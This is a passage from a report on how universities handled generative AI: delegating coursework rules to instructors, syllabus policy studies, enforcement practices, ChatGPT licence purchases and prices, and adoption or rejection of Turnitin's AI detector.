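|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | 31 | About 70% |
| Japan | 37 | 27 | 50–60% |
| China | 42 | 6 | Under 20% |

The Chinese percentage is based on six universities, so it represents at most one of them. More strikingly, 36 of China's leading universities had not issued any guidance of their own. The study describes Chinese policy as centralised and government-led. In Hong Kong, by contrast, HKU and the Chinese University both made AI use depend on the instructor's permission in early 2023.

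### Four explanations for the likeness

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell used the term institutional isomorphism for the tendency of organisations under the same pressures to become alike. They described three ways this can happen. Laws or powerful bodies can force organisations to conform, organisations that are unsure what to do can copy each other, and members of a profession can carry the same norms from one employer to the next.

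LaFrance considers the flagship pattern consistent with this theory. That is true but not very informative, because the theory covers several causes and research has done little to separate them. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, a review of the field, notes that many studies have addressed general questions such as what the policies cover.

Imitation certainly accounts for some of the similarity. American universities' guidance often drew on other universities' work, and EDUCAUSE Review had recommended borrowing another institution's policy as a way to start. The best sign of copying may be the sample syllabus statements. Wang and colleagues found that these typically came in three versions (restrictive, mixed and encouraging), and 43 of the universities in McDonald and colleagues' study offered a similar set. No law requires three versions, but universities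 could easily have arrived at that number independently, and none of these studies traced wording from one university to another.

Imitation is a less convincing explanation for why universities left the decision to instructors. Japanese universities relied more on the education ministry than on their peers, and still left the decision to instructors in more than half of cases. Illingworth thought British universities were working in isolation, partly because they couldn't easily see each other's policies.

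Shared law helps explain why central offices had a role in these policies. American universities must follow federal laws on student records, health information and financial data, and a central office is an obvious way to apply them consistently. These laws predate generative AI and do not prescribe any particular approach to it. They may also have received less attention at first. In late 2023, about 60% of the universities that McDonald and colleagues studied warned instructors about privacy, but only 18% mentioned the legal implications of entering student data into AI tools.

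The same laws do not determine whether a student may outline an essay with a chatbot, so the part of the arrangement that covers coursework needs another explanation.

Sector bodies mostly issued guidance too late to shape university policies. By the time the Russell Group published its principles in July 2023, Aarhus, Sciences Po and HKU had all issued rules, and more than a quarter of the world's top 500 universities had a ChatGPT policy. The United States had no unified national framework, but all 50 flagships delegated. The guide from the U15, the Canadian research universities' association, calls for support adaptable to each discipline, which its members were already providing.

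TEQSA is the body most likely to have changed the outcome, but its influence could be at most one factor among several. Its focus on assessment gives universities a reason to take some decisions away from individual lecturers, but all 20 universities in Poudyal's study answer to TEQSA and only a few did this.

The remaining explanation is that universities left each decision to whoever already had authority over it. LaFrance develops this idea using the "triangle of coordination" between state authority, market forces and academic authority, which the higher education scholar Burton Clark proposed in 1983. In LaFrance's account, academics kept control of teaching, state authority operated through rules on data and legal risk, and market forces showed in universities' efforts to look innovative.

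This explains both halves of the arrangement at once, and several other findings fit it:

- Most flagships did not need to change their integrity codes, because the codes already let instructors decide what help to authorise.
- The British misconduct procedures were there before AI was added to them by the universities' drafters.
- Delegation was rarest in China, where the government has the most control over universities.

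The triangle is less precise than it looks. Clark used it to compare national systems, while LaFrance applies it to offices within a university. A university's IT office is not the state, even if it spends much of its time applying state and federal law. Almost any result would also fit the triangle, since a university's restrictiveness can be attributed to state authority and its enthusiasm to the market.

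The simpler claim about existing authority is easier to test, but it has some apparent exceptions. Lecturers at Deakin, Macquarie and Sydney presumably set their own assignments before 2023, as lecturers elsewhere in Australia did, but the published rules left them less discretion over AI. It is also unclear how the claim applies where authority was already in dispute, as with a campus-wide chatbot licence.

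Who decides under these policies seems to depend mostly on who already had authority. The law seems to explain why the data rules were relatively strict, and imitation why the templates look as they do. This judgement is based on finished documents; minutes and drafts would be much better evidence because they could show whether anyone seriously proposed a different arrangement.

### Whether delegation was a decision

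Universities mostly left authority where it was, in some cases perhaps without deciding to. The University of Idaho clearly made a decision. Its advice was to "create and maintain guidance" on AI in teaching, research and administration, and it concluded that "it is not recommended that a specific policy be developed to address AI". LaFrance cites Idaho as one of several campuses that explained why they had no comprehensive policy on AI in teaching, and that preferred resources they could revise as technology and regulation changed. The University of Kansas urged instructors to put clear expectations in their syllabuses while broader approaches continued to develop, which sounds more like postponing a decision.

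Universities have good reasons to leave AI rules to faculty. A programming course and a poetry workshop need different rules. An American administration that dictated AI use in every course would also overrule faculty on methods of instruction, something the 1966 Statement allows only in exceptional circumstances.

The less flattering interpretation is that universities kept the decisions that exposed them to legal risk and left instructors the ones that involved the most work. McDonald and colleagues warned that guidance could burden instructors, because it often recommended that they extensively revise their teaching. LaFrance made a similar point about interpreting and enforcing the rules, and recommended that universities keep course-level discretion but set common minimum rules on disclosure, attribution and students' responsibility for their work.

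Relying on guidance had another consequence: individual lecturers gained discretion over AI, while the senate they elect often had nothing to vote on.

One way to distinguish a decision from an evasion is to look at what happens when an instructor says nothing about AI. A university that has thought through its delegation should have an answer. The studies by Wang and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both recorded this for institutions where instructors decide:

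| Institutions | Students need the instructor's permission | No default |
|---|---|---|
| 57 American universities (to April 2024) | 27 | 29 |
| 13 Canadian research universities (October 2026) | 4 | 9 |
| 12 Canadian polytechnics (October 2026) | 8 | 4 |

The one remaining American university allowed AI unless the instructor prohibited it. About half of these institutions had no default at all.

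Two Australian universities, Curtin and RMIT, show how much difference a default makes. Their binding rules did not mention AI, and both relied on guidance instead. Curtin's guidance required written permission to use AI, and Poudyal found an answer in all but one of the 15 cases. RMIT directed students to their course requirements but had no default for courses without any, and Poudyal found no answer in ten cases. Both universities would count as leaving the matter to instructors, but only Curtin's guidance covered students whose instructor forgot to mention AI.

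The test is imperfect. McGill University in Montreal states that there should be no default assumption about AI. The choice is plainly deliberate, but it leaves a McGill student in the same position as one at a university that never considered the question.

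## How instructors turned university guidance into course rules

Most universities leave AI use in coursework to their instructors, so each instructor has to write a rule. Texas Tech University's *Generative AI in Teaching & Learning*, updated in autumn 2026, is a fairly typical set of instructions. Faculty may permit AI, partly permit it, or prohibit it. The university strongly recommends that every syllabus include an AI policy explaining which uses are acceptable, what students have to disclose, and how these limits help them learn.

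Instructors were often more cautious than their universities. *A Comparative Analysis of Institutional and Course Generative AI Policies* (Ganguly, Johri and colleagues, 2026) found that, at American research universities, institutional guidance favoured AI use more than computing courses did. This is a little surprising, because AI use is especially common in computing.

### Three choices at one small university

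One small private American university kept an unusually detailed record of its course rules. Sabourin (2026), in *From Caution to Adoption*, tracked more than 3,300 syllabuses there over five semesters. The proportion of courses with a blanket ban on AI fell from 57% in autumn 2023 to 23% in autumn 2025, and the number that required students to use AI rose more than fivefold. (Sabourin is an assistant vice president at St. John Fisher University in Rochester, New York, but the study does not name the university it describes.)

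In 2023 a working group of faculty, staff, librarians, academic leaders and students wrote standard text for every syllabus. The university asked instructors to leave this text unchanged and add one of three statements:

- **Prohibited.** Students could not use generative AI in the course.
- **Permitted.** Students could use it once they had emailed the instructor a plan and received a positive reply.
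- **Required.** Students had to use it as the assignments specified.

The "permitted" option was stricter than its name, and much the same as HKU's ban of February 2023.

The university's AI advisory board rewrote the text in summer 2024. By then, people on campus thought a complete ban was impossible and didn't fit the university's values. The new text let students in any course use AI to study, explore course topics and brainstorm. Instructors still controlled assignments, but they now described which uses of AI they required, allowed and prohibited for each one, so the rules could vary within a single course.

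| Share of courses | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2024 | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only prohibited AI | 57% | 52% | 32% | 34% | 23% |
| Prohibited AI for at least some work | 57% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| Permitted AI for at least some work | 40% | 45% | 63% | 62% | 71% |
| Required AI for at least some work | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 8% |

A large part of the fall in blanket bans came in the semester when the form changed. Before then, an instructor who objected to AI in essays but not in data analysis had to pick one statement to cover both. The later fall, from 34% to 23%, is better evidence that instructors changed their minds, because the choices on the form stayed the same. (The university had by then added a paragraph encouraging students to use AI thoughtfully, which may have had some influence.)

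The share of courses that prohibited AI for at least some work did not fall. Instructors seem to have narrowed their bans more often than they dropped them.

The number of courses requiring AI rose fivefold, from 14 to 79, partly because the study grew from 550 to 866 syllabuses. About nine in ten courses still did not require AI in autumn 2025.

### Two other campuses

Hamline University in Minnesota is also small and private, but its syllabuses were quite different. In December 2024 its full-time faculty voted unanimously that every syllabus should describe the course's approach to AI. *From Reluctance to Engagement* (2026), which covers 1,716 Hamline syllabuses from autumn 2022 to spring 2025, found that about six months after the vote, only half of syllabuses had an AI policy. Around half of that year's policies were prohibitive or punitive, and only 5% connected AI to course goals and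 invited discussion.

Some of the gap may exist because Sabourin's university gave instructors text to choose from, while Hamline's vote left instructors to describe their own approach. Timing probably explains some of it too, since the Hamline data end before the semester in which Sabourin found the lowest share of blanket bans.

Of the 53 Hamline faculty members who answered a survey in 2025, 98% thought the university was responsible for teaching students to use AI ethically and effectively, but fewer than half were interested in designing assignments that would expose students to it.

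A much larger study from a public university in Texas, Chirikov's *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (2026), used a language model to read 31,692 syllabuses from 2021 to 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), the strict rules that followed ChatGPT's release eased in every field except the arts and humanities. The share of course materials that asked students to attribute their AI use rose from 1% in early 2023 to 29% by the end of 2025.

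Instructors on other campuses also moved away from blanket bans, but there is little reason to expect that they did so to the same extent or at the same speed as on Sabourin's campus. Syllabi also don't show whether students followed the rules or whether instructors enforced them.

### Rules that students obey and rules that they hide from

In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how students and instructors respond to particular rules. They first collected 694 documents from 101 American universities and identified nine recurring rules.

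| Rule | Universities with it in at least one document (of 101) |
|---|---|
| Check with the instructor before using AI | 101 |
| Take responsibility for errors, bias or unethical content in AI output | 98 |
| Disclose AI use | 96 |
| Submit only your own work | 93 |
| Keep confidential information out of AI systems | 92 |
| Do not generate content with AI | 91 |
| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 |
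| Expect penalties for unacceptable use | 87 |
| Do not pass off AI content as your own, which is dishonest | 77 |

AI agents did most of the coding. A researcher checked 342 of their labels and agreed with 331, but did not look for passages that the agents had missed.

The collection includes sample syllabus statements, so the 91 universities with a rule against generating content did not necessarily ban AI. The median university had six documents from four kinds of office.

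Mehreen and colleagues then interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors, asking each to pick three or four of the nine rules to discuss. The most interesting result is the contrast between the rule "Passing off AI-generated content as your own constitutes academic dishonesty" and the rule that makes students accountable for anything inaccurate, biased or unethical in the AI output they submit.

The dishonesty rule discouraged some students from disclosing AI use, though in principle it should encourage disclosure, since a student who admits using AI isn't passing off its work as their own. One student said of this rule, "I pretend not to use it", and expected instructors to see students who disclosed AI use as lazy and mark them down. Another thought an instructor who knew about the AI would grade more critically. These students took the word "dishonesty" as a sign of what the instructor thought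 of AI in general, and concluded that it was safer to say nothing.

The accountability rule assumes that students may use AI and holds them responsible for the result. One instructor graded whatever students submitted, whether or not an error came from AI. Students mostly accepted this, and several already made a habit of checking AI output. Another instructor described students coming to office hours to clear up points on which AI had misled them, which would have been hard to do if they were hiding their use of it.

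The evidence that the dishonesty rule makes some students hide their AI use is stronger than the evidence that the accountability rule makes them disclose it. The interviews show students accepting responsibility for errors, which is different from disclosing AI use. The clearest account of easy disclosure came from a student whose instructor had openly encouraged AI and asked only for correct citations. The effect of a rule's wording is hard to separate from the effect of the instructor's attitude, because an instructor who is relaxed about AI will probably also write a more relaxed rule. An experiment could separate them by giving similar classes different wording, but Mehreen and colleagues did not run one.

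Even the most common rule, checking with the instructor, can discourage students from speaking up. One student didn't ask for fear of being told not to use AI while everyone else kept using it.

Instructors and students both discussed the disclosure rule most, and students found it easy to follow. Several instructors thought it was too easy, because a single sentence saying that a student used AI doesn't show what they used it for. Only two instructors and five students were interested in the rule on confidential data, although universities' IT offices emphasised it more than any other.

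### How instructors enforced their rules

For *To Police or to Guide*, Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 computer science instructors at nine American institutions. The instructors thought AI was harming students' learning. They thought, for example, that students turned to it before trying to fix their own mistakes, and that students mistook following an explanation of code for understanding it. But most of the instructors' rules were designed to protect grades, which they could control more directly.

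Nine of the 13 instructors had moved to exams on paper. A tenth had moved assessment into the classroom but still allowed laptops. Some also made exams count for more. One gave them 65% of the final grade, and another failed anyone who scored below 50% on the exams combined, however good their homework was. An instructor who suffered from test anxiety disliked putting students through exams but saw no other way to find out what the students had learned.

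Catching AI use in homework was much harder. One instructor let students use only the programming features covered in class, and about half the class lost marks on the first assignment for using a function that had not been covered. The instructor took this as a sign of AI use, but a student who had learned the function from a book would also have lost marks. Another instructor went through recordings of students' work, some of them hours long, and had time to report only a quarter of the cases.

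Nine of the instructors said that enforcing AI rules was not really feasible. One whose syllabus treated AI-generated code as misconduct called the rule "an empty threat". Another set no restrictions, explaining, "I can only have a policy if I can enforce it".

Several instructors stopped looking for AI in homework and left students who had depended on it to face the consequences in the exam. This saves a lot of work, but Gu and colleagues point out that failing an exam doesn't teach a student how to study better. They prefer frequent, low-stakes tests. One instructor let students who did badly on a first test come in, go over the questions and try again. Another found that students more readily admitted using AI once lectures treated learning rather than AI as the issue, which fits what Mehreen and colleagues heard from students.

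Thirteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, or which approach works. Some larger-scale evidence suggests that instructors changed how they assess students. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 36,357 syllabuses to estimate how much of each final grade came from work that students could do with AI out of the instructor's sight. This share peaked during the pandemic and then fell, although the median stayed above its pre-pandemic level. The fall began before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't fully explain it. The study found no robust rise in grades after ChatGPT's release in courses where this share was higher, perhaps partly because instructors had adjusted their assessments.

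### One essay in four courses

Suppose a student writes an essay on housing policy, with her own argument and evidence. She then asks a chatbot to tighten the prose and accepts most of its suggestions. The table shows how the rules of four invented courses, similar to the rules above, would apply to her essay.

| Course | Rule | Has she broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| English composition | No generative AI | Yes |
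| Sociology | AI only after the instructor approves an emailed plan | Yes, unless she had a reply before she started |
| Economics | AI for proofreading but not for revising | It depends on what "tighten the prose" counts as |
| Urban planning | AI allowed with disclosure; students answer for errors | No, if she discloses it, though she loses marks if the chatbot altered a figure |

She may well think she has done nothing wrong in any of them. In a YouGov survey, 78% of students considered it acceptable to have AI suggest improvements to work they had already written, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*.

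The economics rule looks the most reasonable but may be the hardest to follow. Among the Texas policies that mentioned these tasks, 79% banned AI for drafting or revising, but only 17% banned it for editing or proofreading. Tightening prose could count as revising or editing, so whether most instructors would forbid it depends on how they classify it.

None of the four instructors could reliably tell from the essay what she had done. If she discloses the editing in English composition, she admits to misconduct, but she will probably face no consequences if she says nothing. The ban therefore most disadvantages students who admit breaking it or who obey it while others don't. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities, in which 67% of those who used AI in their studies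 said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. The other third did not say this, even though they risked nothing by saying it in a survey.

### Is the discretion worth its costs?

The best argument for letting instructors decide is that AI affects different kinds of learning differently. In Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a British study, a representative of about 200 students in subjects from writing to programming said the artists were generally very against AI and the programmers very for it. An AI summary defeats the purpose of a reading course, as an instructor in Mehreen and colleagues' study pointed out, but may be harmless in other courses. Even a single course can need more than one rule. An instructor interviewed by Gu and colleagues was more open to AI in a group project that resembled professional software work than in an individual project meant to show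 students how well they knew Java.

This argument justifies different rules for different subjects and assignments, but not all of the variation that students met. At Hamline, policies depended almost entirely on individual instructors' preferences rather than on the department, programme or level of the course, so students on the same programme often received contradictory messages.

Academic freedom, the principle that academics should be able to teach and research without outside interference, is a better argument for letting each instructor set their own AI rules. It is a good reason for a provost not to impose one rule on every course, but colleagues in a department can still agree on some common terms.

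A physics department described in *A Workshop Series for Effective Use of AI in Uncertain Times* (2026) did roughly this. Its campus had decided to make no policy statements on AI. At a workshop, instructors compared the syllabus statements already in use and agreed that the department should offer shared templates, ranging from no AI use to full use, while leaving the choice to each instructor. Ho and colleagues report that McMaster University in Canada directs instructors to norms that programmes set with their department chairs. Neither arrangement would make the four rules in the example identical, but shared definitions could at least settle whether "revising" includes tightening a sentence.

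Common terms would do less to reduce instructors' workload. Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design*, interviewed 13 computing instructors who had already changed their courses because of AI, and surveyed a broader group of 169. One interviewee moved most of the credit for submitted code to weekly meetings in which students explained their work. These meetings probably test understanding much better than a disclosure statement does, but they take staff time every week and require detailed instructions to keep the grading consistent. Another interviewee said the changes would not have happened without outside funding. In the survey, 85% said they were likely to change their curriculum in response to students' AI use, but only 26% thought institutional constraints or policies had helped them integrate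 AI.

Rules that nobody can check are the hardest to defend. An instructor in New Zealand told Lau and colleagues about a "two-lane" policy that removes many of them. Instructors there set the AI rules for supervised assessments, but cannot forbid AI in unsupervised work such as take-home programming exercises. Honest students therefore no longer lose out by obeying a ban that others ignore. But a lecturer who believes students learn to write by writing essays alone, without AI, can't require this and has to find a supervised alternative. That trade-off seems reasonable in a large programming course, but much less so in a small writing seminar where the instructor sees every draft.

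Under a two-lane policy, it also matters more which AI tools a student can afford. In Lau and colleagues' survey, 78% agreed that unequal access to paid tools could create or worsen gaps in learning and in preparation for work. None of the 13 interviewees reported a course rule that distinguished paid from free tools. Such a rule would probably achieve little, since an instructor can't easily check which version a student used and usually has no budget to buy accounts for the class.

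## How universities bought AI tools

An instructor who wants a whole class to use the same AI tool usually needs someone else to pay for it. *Making AI Generative for Higher Education* (Baytas and Ruediger, 2025) reported on 246 interviews, most of them conducted by research teams at 19 American and Canadian universities in spring 2024. Instructors and researchers were concerned about getting secure, affordable access to generative AI. So some faculty wanted their universities to buy AI tools, even though faculty often had little say in what their universities bought.

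Universities acquired AI by six main routes. The usual pattern looks like this, although campuses vary:

| Route | Who decides | Usual reviews | Where faculty could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase on a card | The individual or department | Often none | They choose the tool themselves |
| AI added to existing software | The vendor, unless the university can switch it off | Often none until renewal | By asking the IT office to switch it off, or at renewal |
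| Service built in-house | The CIO, often with the provost | Security, privacy, accessibility | On the committee that sets the requirements |
| Small pilot | The CIO or a sponsoring department | Security and privacy | By proposing projects and judging the results |
| Campus licence | The president or CIO | Procurement, security, privacy, legal | In the senate or an AI committee, before anyone signs |
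| System-wide contract | The system's central office | The same, plus any statewide rules | In a system-wide senate, before anyone signs |

Campus licences and system-wide contracts are both enterprise licences, which give a whole institution access to a product under negotiated terms. They spread quickly. In the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), 61% of technology officers said their institution gave students generative AI through an institution-wide licence, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 130 of the 2,379 officers invited took part, but the increase is much larger than the survey's eight-point margin of error.

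### What the buyers said

In October and November 2024 the American Council on Education (ACE), an association of colleges and universities, worked with EDUCAUSE to interview 12 CIOs, other IT leaders and procurement professionals. EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education* combines these interviews with figures from EDUCAUSE's November 2024 survey:

- 50% said their institution was increasing access to AI tools.
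- 39% said it was concentrating on short-term pilots.
- 37% said it was funding AI licences for faculty, staff or students.
- 19% said it was budgeting for the long-term costs of AI.
- 9% said its security and privacy policies sufficiently addressed the risks of AI.

These figures are also shares of respondents, not institutions. About twice as many respondents reported paying for licences as reported budgeting for AI in the long term. About a third of the executive leaders surveyed thought their institution had probably underestimated its AI costs.

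A large technology purchase typically goes through IT and security staff, the procurement office, lawyers, the privacy office and sometimes risk managers. The process can be frustratingly slow. None of these reviewers is responsible for asking whether a tool helps students learn. Some universities have vendors fill in the HECVAT, a standard spreadsheet of security and privacy questions that now includes questions on AI. The interviewees wanted a broader checklist that would also cover accuracy and equity. A faculty senate could influence many purchases at once fairly easily by adding questions about teaching to a form like this.

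The study covers the buyers' side only, because it did not interview any faculty about what the university had bought for them.

### Cards and software updates

Some faculty and staff skip the reviews by paying with a university or personal card. This lets them choose any tool, but without a contract the university has no control over what the vendor does with any student data they enter. They may do this because their university doesn't provide the tools they want. In EDUCAUSE's autumn 2025 survey, 23% of faculty who wanted AI tools for work said their institution provided none of them, compared with 10% of respondents overall.

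A university can make individual purchases of AI tools safer. The University of Illinois WebStore, in its listing *ChatGPT EDU Named User License Access*, offers faculty and staff single accounts for ChatGPT Edu, the version OpenAI sells to universities. The annual price was $112.50, payable by card. Individuals still decide whether to buy, but the account is tied to their university login.

Vendors can also add AI to software that the university reviewed years earlier. They do not always tell customers, according to EDUCAUSE Review, although some let the university choose whether to turn it on. There is no new purchase to trigger a review, and often no extra charge to draw attention to the change. The University of Southern California, for example, already had Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot through existing contracts when it bought ChatGPT.

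### Michigan builds its own service

The University of Michigan was one of the first universities to build its own AI tools. In 2023 its provost and its CIO, Ravi Pendse, convened a committee of 20 faculty, students and staff. On 30 June the committee reported that ChatGPT worked poorly with the screen readers many students relied on, gave a more powerful version to students who could pay, and raised privacy problems because users' queries went to OpenAI. The committee recommended that the university provide secure and equitably accessible tools "as soon as feasible".

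Pendse's department gave itself until 21 August, a little over seven weeks, and met the deadline with a team of about a dozen people. EDUCAUSE Review's *How (and Why) the University of Michigan Built Its Own Closed Generative* describes how the team licensed a language model from Microsoft and ran it in a closed environment, so that queries did not reach OpenAI. Michigan still depended on a vendor, but it controlled the interface and the data rules and could add other models.

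The university launched three tools:

- **U-M GPT**, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, was free for everyone.
- **U-M Maizey** let people build a chatbot on their own documents. It was free until 30 September according to the University of Michigan (2023), and after that departments or projects paid.
- **U-M GPT Toolkit** let developers and researchers build and run their own models, for a fee.

Staff could use all three with student records but not with health information.

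This route gave faculty more influence than most, because the committee reported before the university had chosen a product. The committee left open how to provide the tools, and the IT leaders decided to build them.

The tools had an average of 15,000 users a day when the case study appeared in 2024, and more than 49 institutions had asked Michigan for advice. The case study relies on Pendse and Robert Jones, who led the development team, and it does not give the cost. Harvard and the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, announced their own platforms in September 2023, according to Ithaka S+R's *Is Your University Building a Custom AI Platform?* But only 2% of the technology officers in the 2026 survey said their students had a custom-built tool. Many small colleges could not put a dozen people on a project like this for a summer.

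### Arizona State starts with a partnership

Arizona State University chose a vendor before asking its faculty and staff how to use the product. On 18 January 2024 it announced that it was the first university to collaborate with OpenAI, which would provide ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. From February, faculty and staff could propose projects in student success, research and administration. Arizona State University's *A new collaboration with OpenAI charts the future of AI* (2024) quotes the university's president, its CIO and OpenAI's chief operating officer. It does not give a price or mention the faculty senate, though the senate may have discussed the plan elsewhere.

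Arizona State University had started more than 200 projects by the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT Edu. The university said it had played a key role in informing the product, and its CIO, Lev Gonick, said it had a long history of helping companies "inform their market strategy for education". Advising a supplier may well get a university a better product, but it also gives the university a stake in the product's success. This is awkward if the same people have to judge whether the projects worked.

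Arizona State later bought ChatGPT subscriptions for all its students and faculty. The people ACE and EDUCAUSE interviewed recommended this general sequence of starting with a short contract, learning from it and then considering a larger one. A pilot is useful for that decision only if someone measures the results, and in autumn 2025 just 13% of EDUCAUSE's respondents said their institution was measuring the return on AI tools for work. Before a pilot begins, faculty could ask what result would lead the university to drop the product.

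### What universities paid for ChatGPT

By December 2025 OpenAI had sold more than 700,000 ChatGPT licences to about 35 American universities, according to a Bloomberg review of purchase orders summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Has Sold 700K ChatGPT Licenses to American Colleges*. Universities that bought in bulk paid a few dollars per user a month, compared with $20 for smaller education orders and up to $60 for companies. The true total was probably higher, because private universities' purchasing records are hard to get.

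The University of Southern California, a private university, pays $3.1 million a year for ChatGPT Edu for 80,000 users, according to Daily Trojan's *USC’s ChatGPT Edu subscription costs $3.1 million per year, provost says*. Negotiations started at $1.5 million for 5,500 accounts, or about $23 per account a month, and ended at $2.50 per account a month, plus credits for advanced features. Twelve faculty members had criticised the university for not revealing the cost after it laid off more than 1,000 employees. Faculty then asked about the cost at an Academic Senate meeting, and the provost gave the full figure the same day. At that meeting, the chair of the president's AI committee said the committee had not yet addressed how the subscription would affect academic integrity, although students already had access.

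The University of South Carolina, a public university, paid OpenAI $1.5 million for its first year of ChatGPT, which included 1 million credits for advanced features. Students and staff used 30 million credits, and OpenAI waived the extra $1 million bill. For 2026–27, the university signed a $2.5 million contract with 40 million credits, without inviting competing bids. Brice Bible, the university's head of IT, told News From The States that other companies' rates were much higher and that faculty and students were "already deeply embedded" in ChatGPT (*USC among top college users of ChatGPT, renews OpenAI contract for $2.5M*, 2026). The second reason would apply to almost any product that people had used heavily for a year, so the first contract can strongly influence the next one.

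Under the new contract, academics also have to consider whose work deserves more AI use. Each student gets 60 credits a month, enough for one "deep research" query (a long, multi-step task) and two images. Students who need more for a project can press a button to ask their professor, and deans have extra credits to distribute. The university's AI rules had not previously needed to cover such decisions.

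System-wide contracts can be much cheaper per person. In November 2026, the University of California announced a contract with OpenAI for $1.2 million a year (Daily Bruin, *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs*, 2026). It covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff (Faisal, *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026). Under an earlier contract, UC Davis had cut the price of a staff account from $240 to $144 a year, with daily usage limits (UC Davis, *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*).

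| Buyer | What it bought | Approximate price per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| University of California system | All students, faculty and staff, from December 2026 | $2 |
| University of South Carolina, 2025–26 | All students and staff | $31 |
| University of Southern California | 80,000 users | $39 |
| University of South Carolina, 2026–27 | All students and staff, with more credits | $52 |
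| University of Illinois | Single staff accounts | $112.50 |
| University of California, Davis | Single staff accounts, after the price cut | $144 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The first four divide the total price by everyone the contract covers, whether or not they use it. At South Carolina, only about 25,000 people had signed up, so the first year's price was about $60 for each of them. The contracts also include different amounts of advanced use. Clemson University, also in South Carolina, paid $3 million for one year and attributed the higher price to its custom AI tools.

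AI contracts have drawn objections even when prices were low. *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (LAist, 2026) reported that faculty called the University of California's contract "unwise". At $2 a head, the cost was probably not their main concern. The University of Maine System signed a two-year contract for ChatGPT Edu in May 2026, which *UMaine goes all in on AI amid upcoming layoffs and tech fears* (Turman, 2026) covered in the context of job cuts.

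Licence costs are also becoming harder to predict. The University of Connecticut's fixed price for ChatGPT used to include advanced models. From July 2026 it covered basic models and a few advanced features, and anyone who wanted the most capable models paid by usage, according to UConn's *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026) reports that education and research bodies issued a joint statement in October 2026 asking AI companies to be more open about costs.

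### Why similar universities pay different prices

Many software vendors do not publish their prices. They negotiate with each university separately and can require it to keep the price and terms confidential. Several IT leaders told ACE and EDUCAUSE interviewers that they thought vendors kept prices secret on purpose. Without seeing the price, neither a rival university nor a faculty senate can judge whether a contract is good value.

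The interviewees also thought vendors favoured large institutions, which bring in more money per contract, and elite ones, which make a product look good. Small colleges could struggle to get a vendor to talk to them.

The clearest evidence of unequal prices comes from Turnitin, a company best known for software that checks student work for plagiarism. The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025) used public records from about 60 California institutions and the City University of New York. These are some of the prices for the same product in 2021–22:

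| Buyer | Price per student |
|---|---|
| City University of New York | $1.79 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $2.11 |
| California State University, Long Beach | $3.03 |
| Antelope Valley College | $3.03 |
| UC Irvine, Division of Continuing Education | $6.50 |

Michel Davidoff, who used to help negotiate technology purchases for the California State University system, attributed Berkeley's low price to its reputation, saying "everyone wants the Berkeley logo on the website". Buying in a group helps, but a larger group does not always get a lower price. California's community colleges buy Turnitin through a league with more than four times as many colleges as the California State system, yet they pay more per student.

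In the 2026 survey of technology officers, 65% reported joint purchasing agreements with other institutions. These agreements probably save money, but they also give each campus's faculty less say in what is bought.

### The AI detector that came with the plagiarism checker

On 4 April 2023, Turnitin added an AI detector to the software that instructors already used, at first at no extra cost (Turnitin, 2023). Universities did not have to order it. Unless someone objected, instructors began to see an estimate of how much of each student's work AI had written.

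Vanderbilt University complained in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that Turnitin had given it less than 24 hours' notice of the detector, no option at the time to turn it off, and no information on how it worked. Turnitin agreed to hide the score for some customers who asked, including Cambridge. These were about 2% of its customers, according to Turnitin's figure in Honi Soit, the University of Sydney's student newspaper. Most of the others probably got the detector without anyone on campus deciding to adopt it. Xiao and colleagues found no ChatGPT policy at nearly three-quarters of the world's top 500 universities in spring 2023, so some universities probably had an AI detector before they had a rule about AI.

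Learning-technology staff often led the decisions to reject Turnitin's AI detector. At the University of British Columbia, the leadership group of the learning-technology hub kept the detector off with the support of both campuses' provosts, according to UBC's *Winter 2023 Update* (2023). An IT unit at Oregon State University disabled it after testing it for several months and consulting the teaching centre and the online-learning division, according to the university's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023).

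Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, mainly because it could lead to false accusations against students. Turnitin claimed that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, so at that rate the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also cited evidence that AI detectors were more likely to flag the work of non-native English speakers.

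In 2024 price became another reason for universities not to have an AI detector. During contract talks with the California State system, Turnitin said the free trial would end on 1 June and the detector would become a paid extra. San Francisco State lost the detector as a result, as Alvarado (2024) told staff in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*. Only six campuses in the system initially paid for the upgrade. The chancellor's office then reported that there was more demand but that campuses couldn't afford it, and Turnitin offered a further discount if the office bought for the whole system. Sixteen more campuses got the detector for about $100,200. By then the system had also contracted with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT.

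Some universities have since dropped Turnitin completely:

- Capilano University in Canada ended its licence in April 2026. Capilano University's *Turnitin Access Ends April 30th* (2026) cites budget, privacy, equity and doubts about how well the software worked now that students had generative AI. Capilano had never enabled the AI detector.
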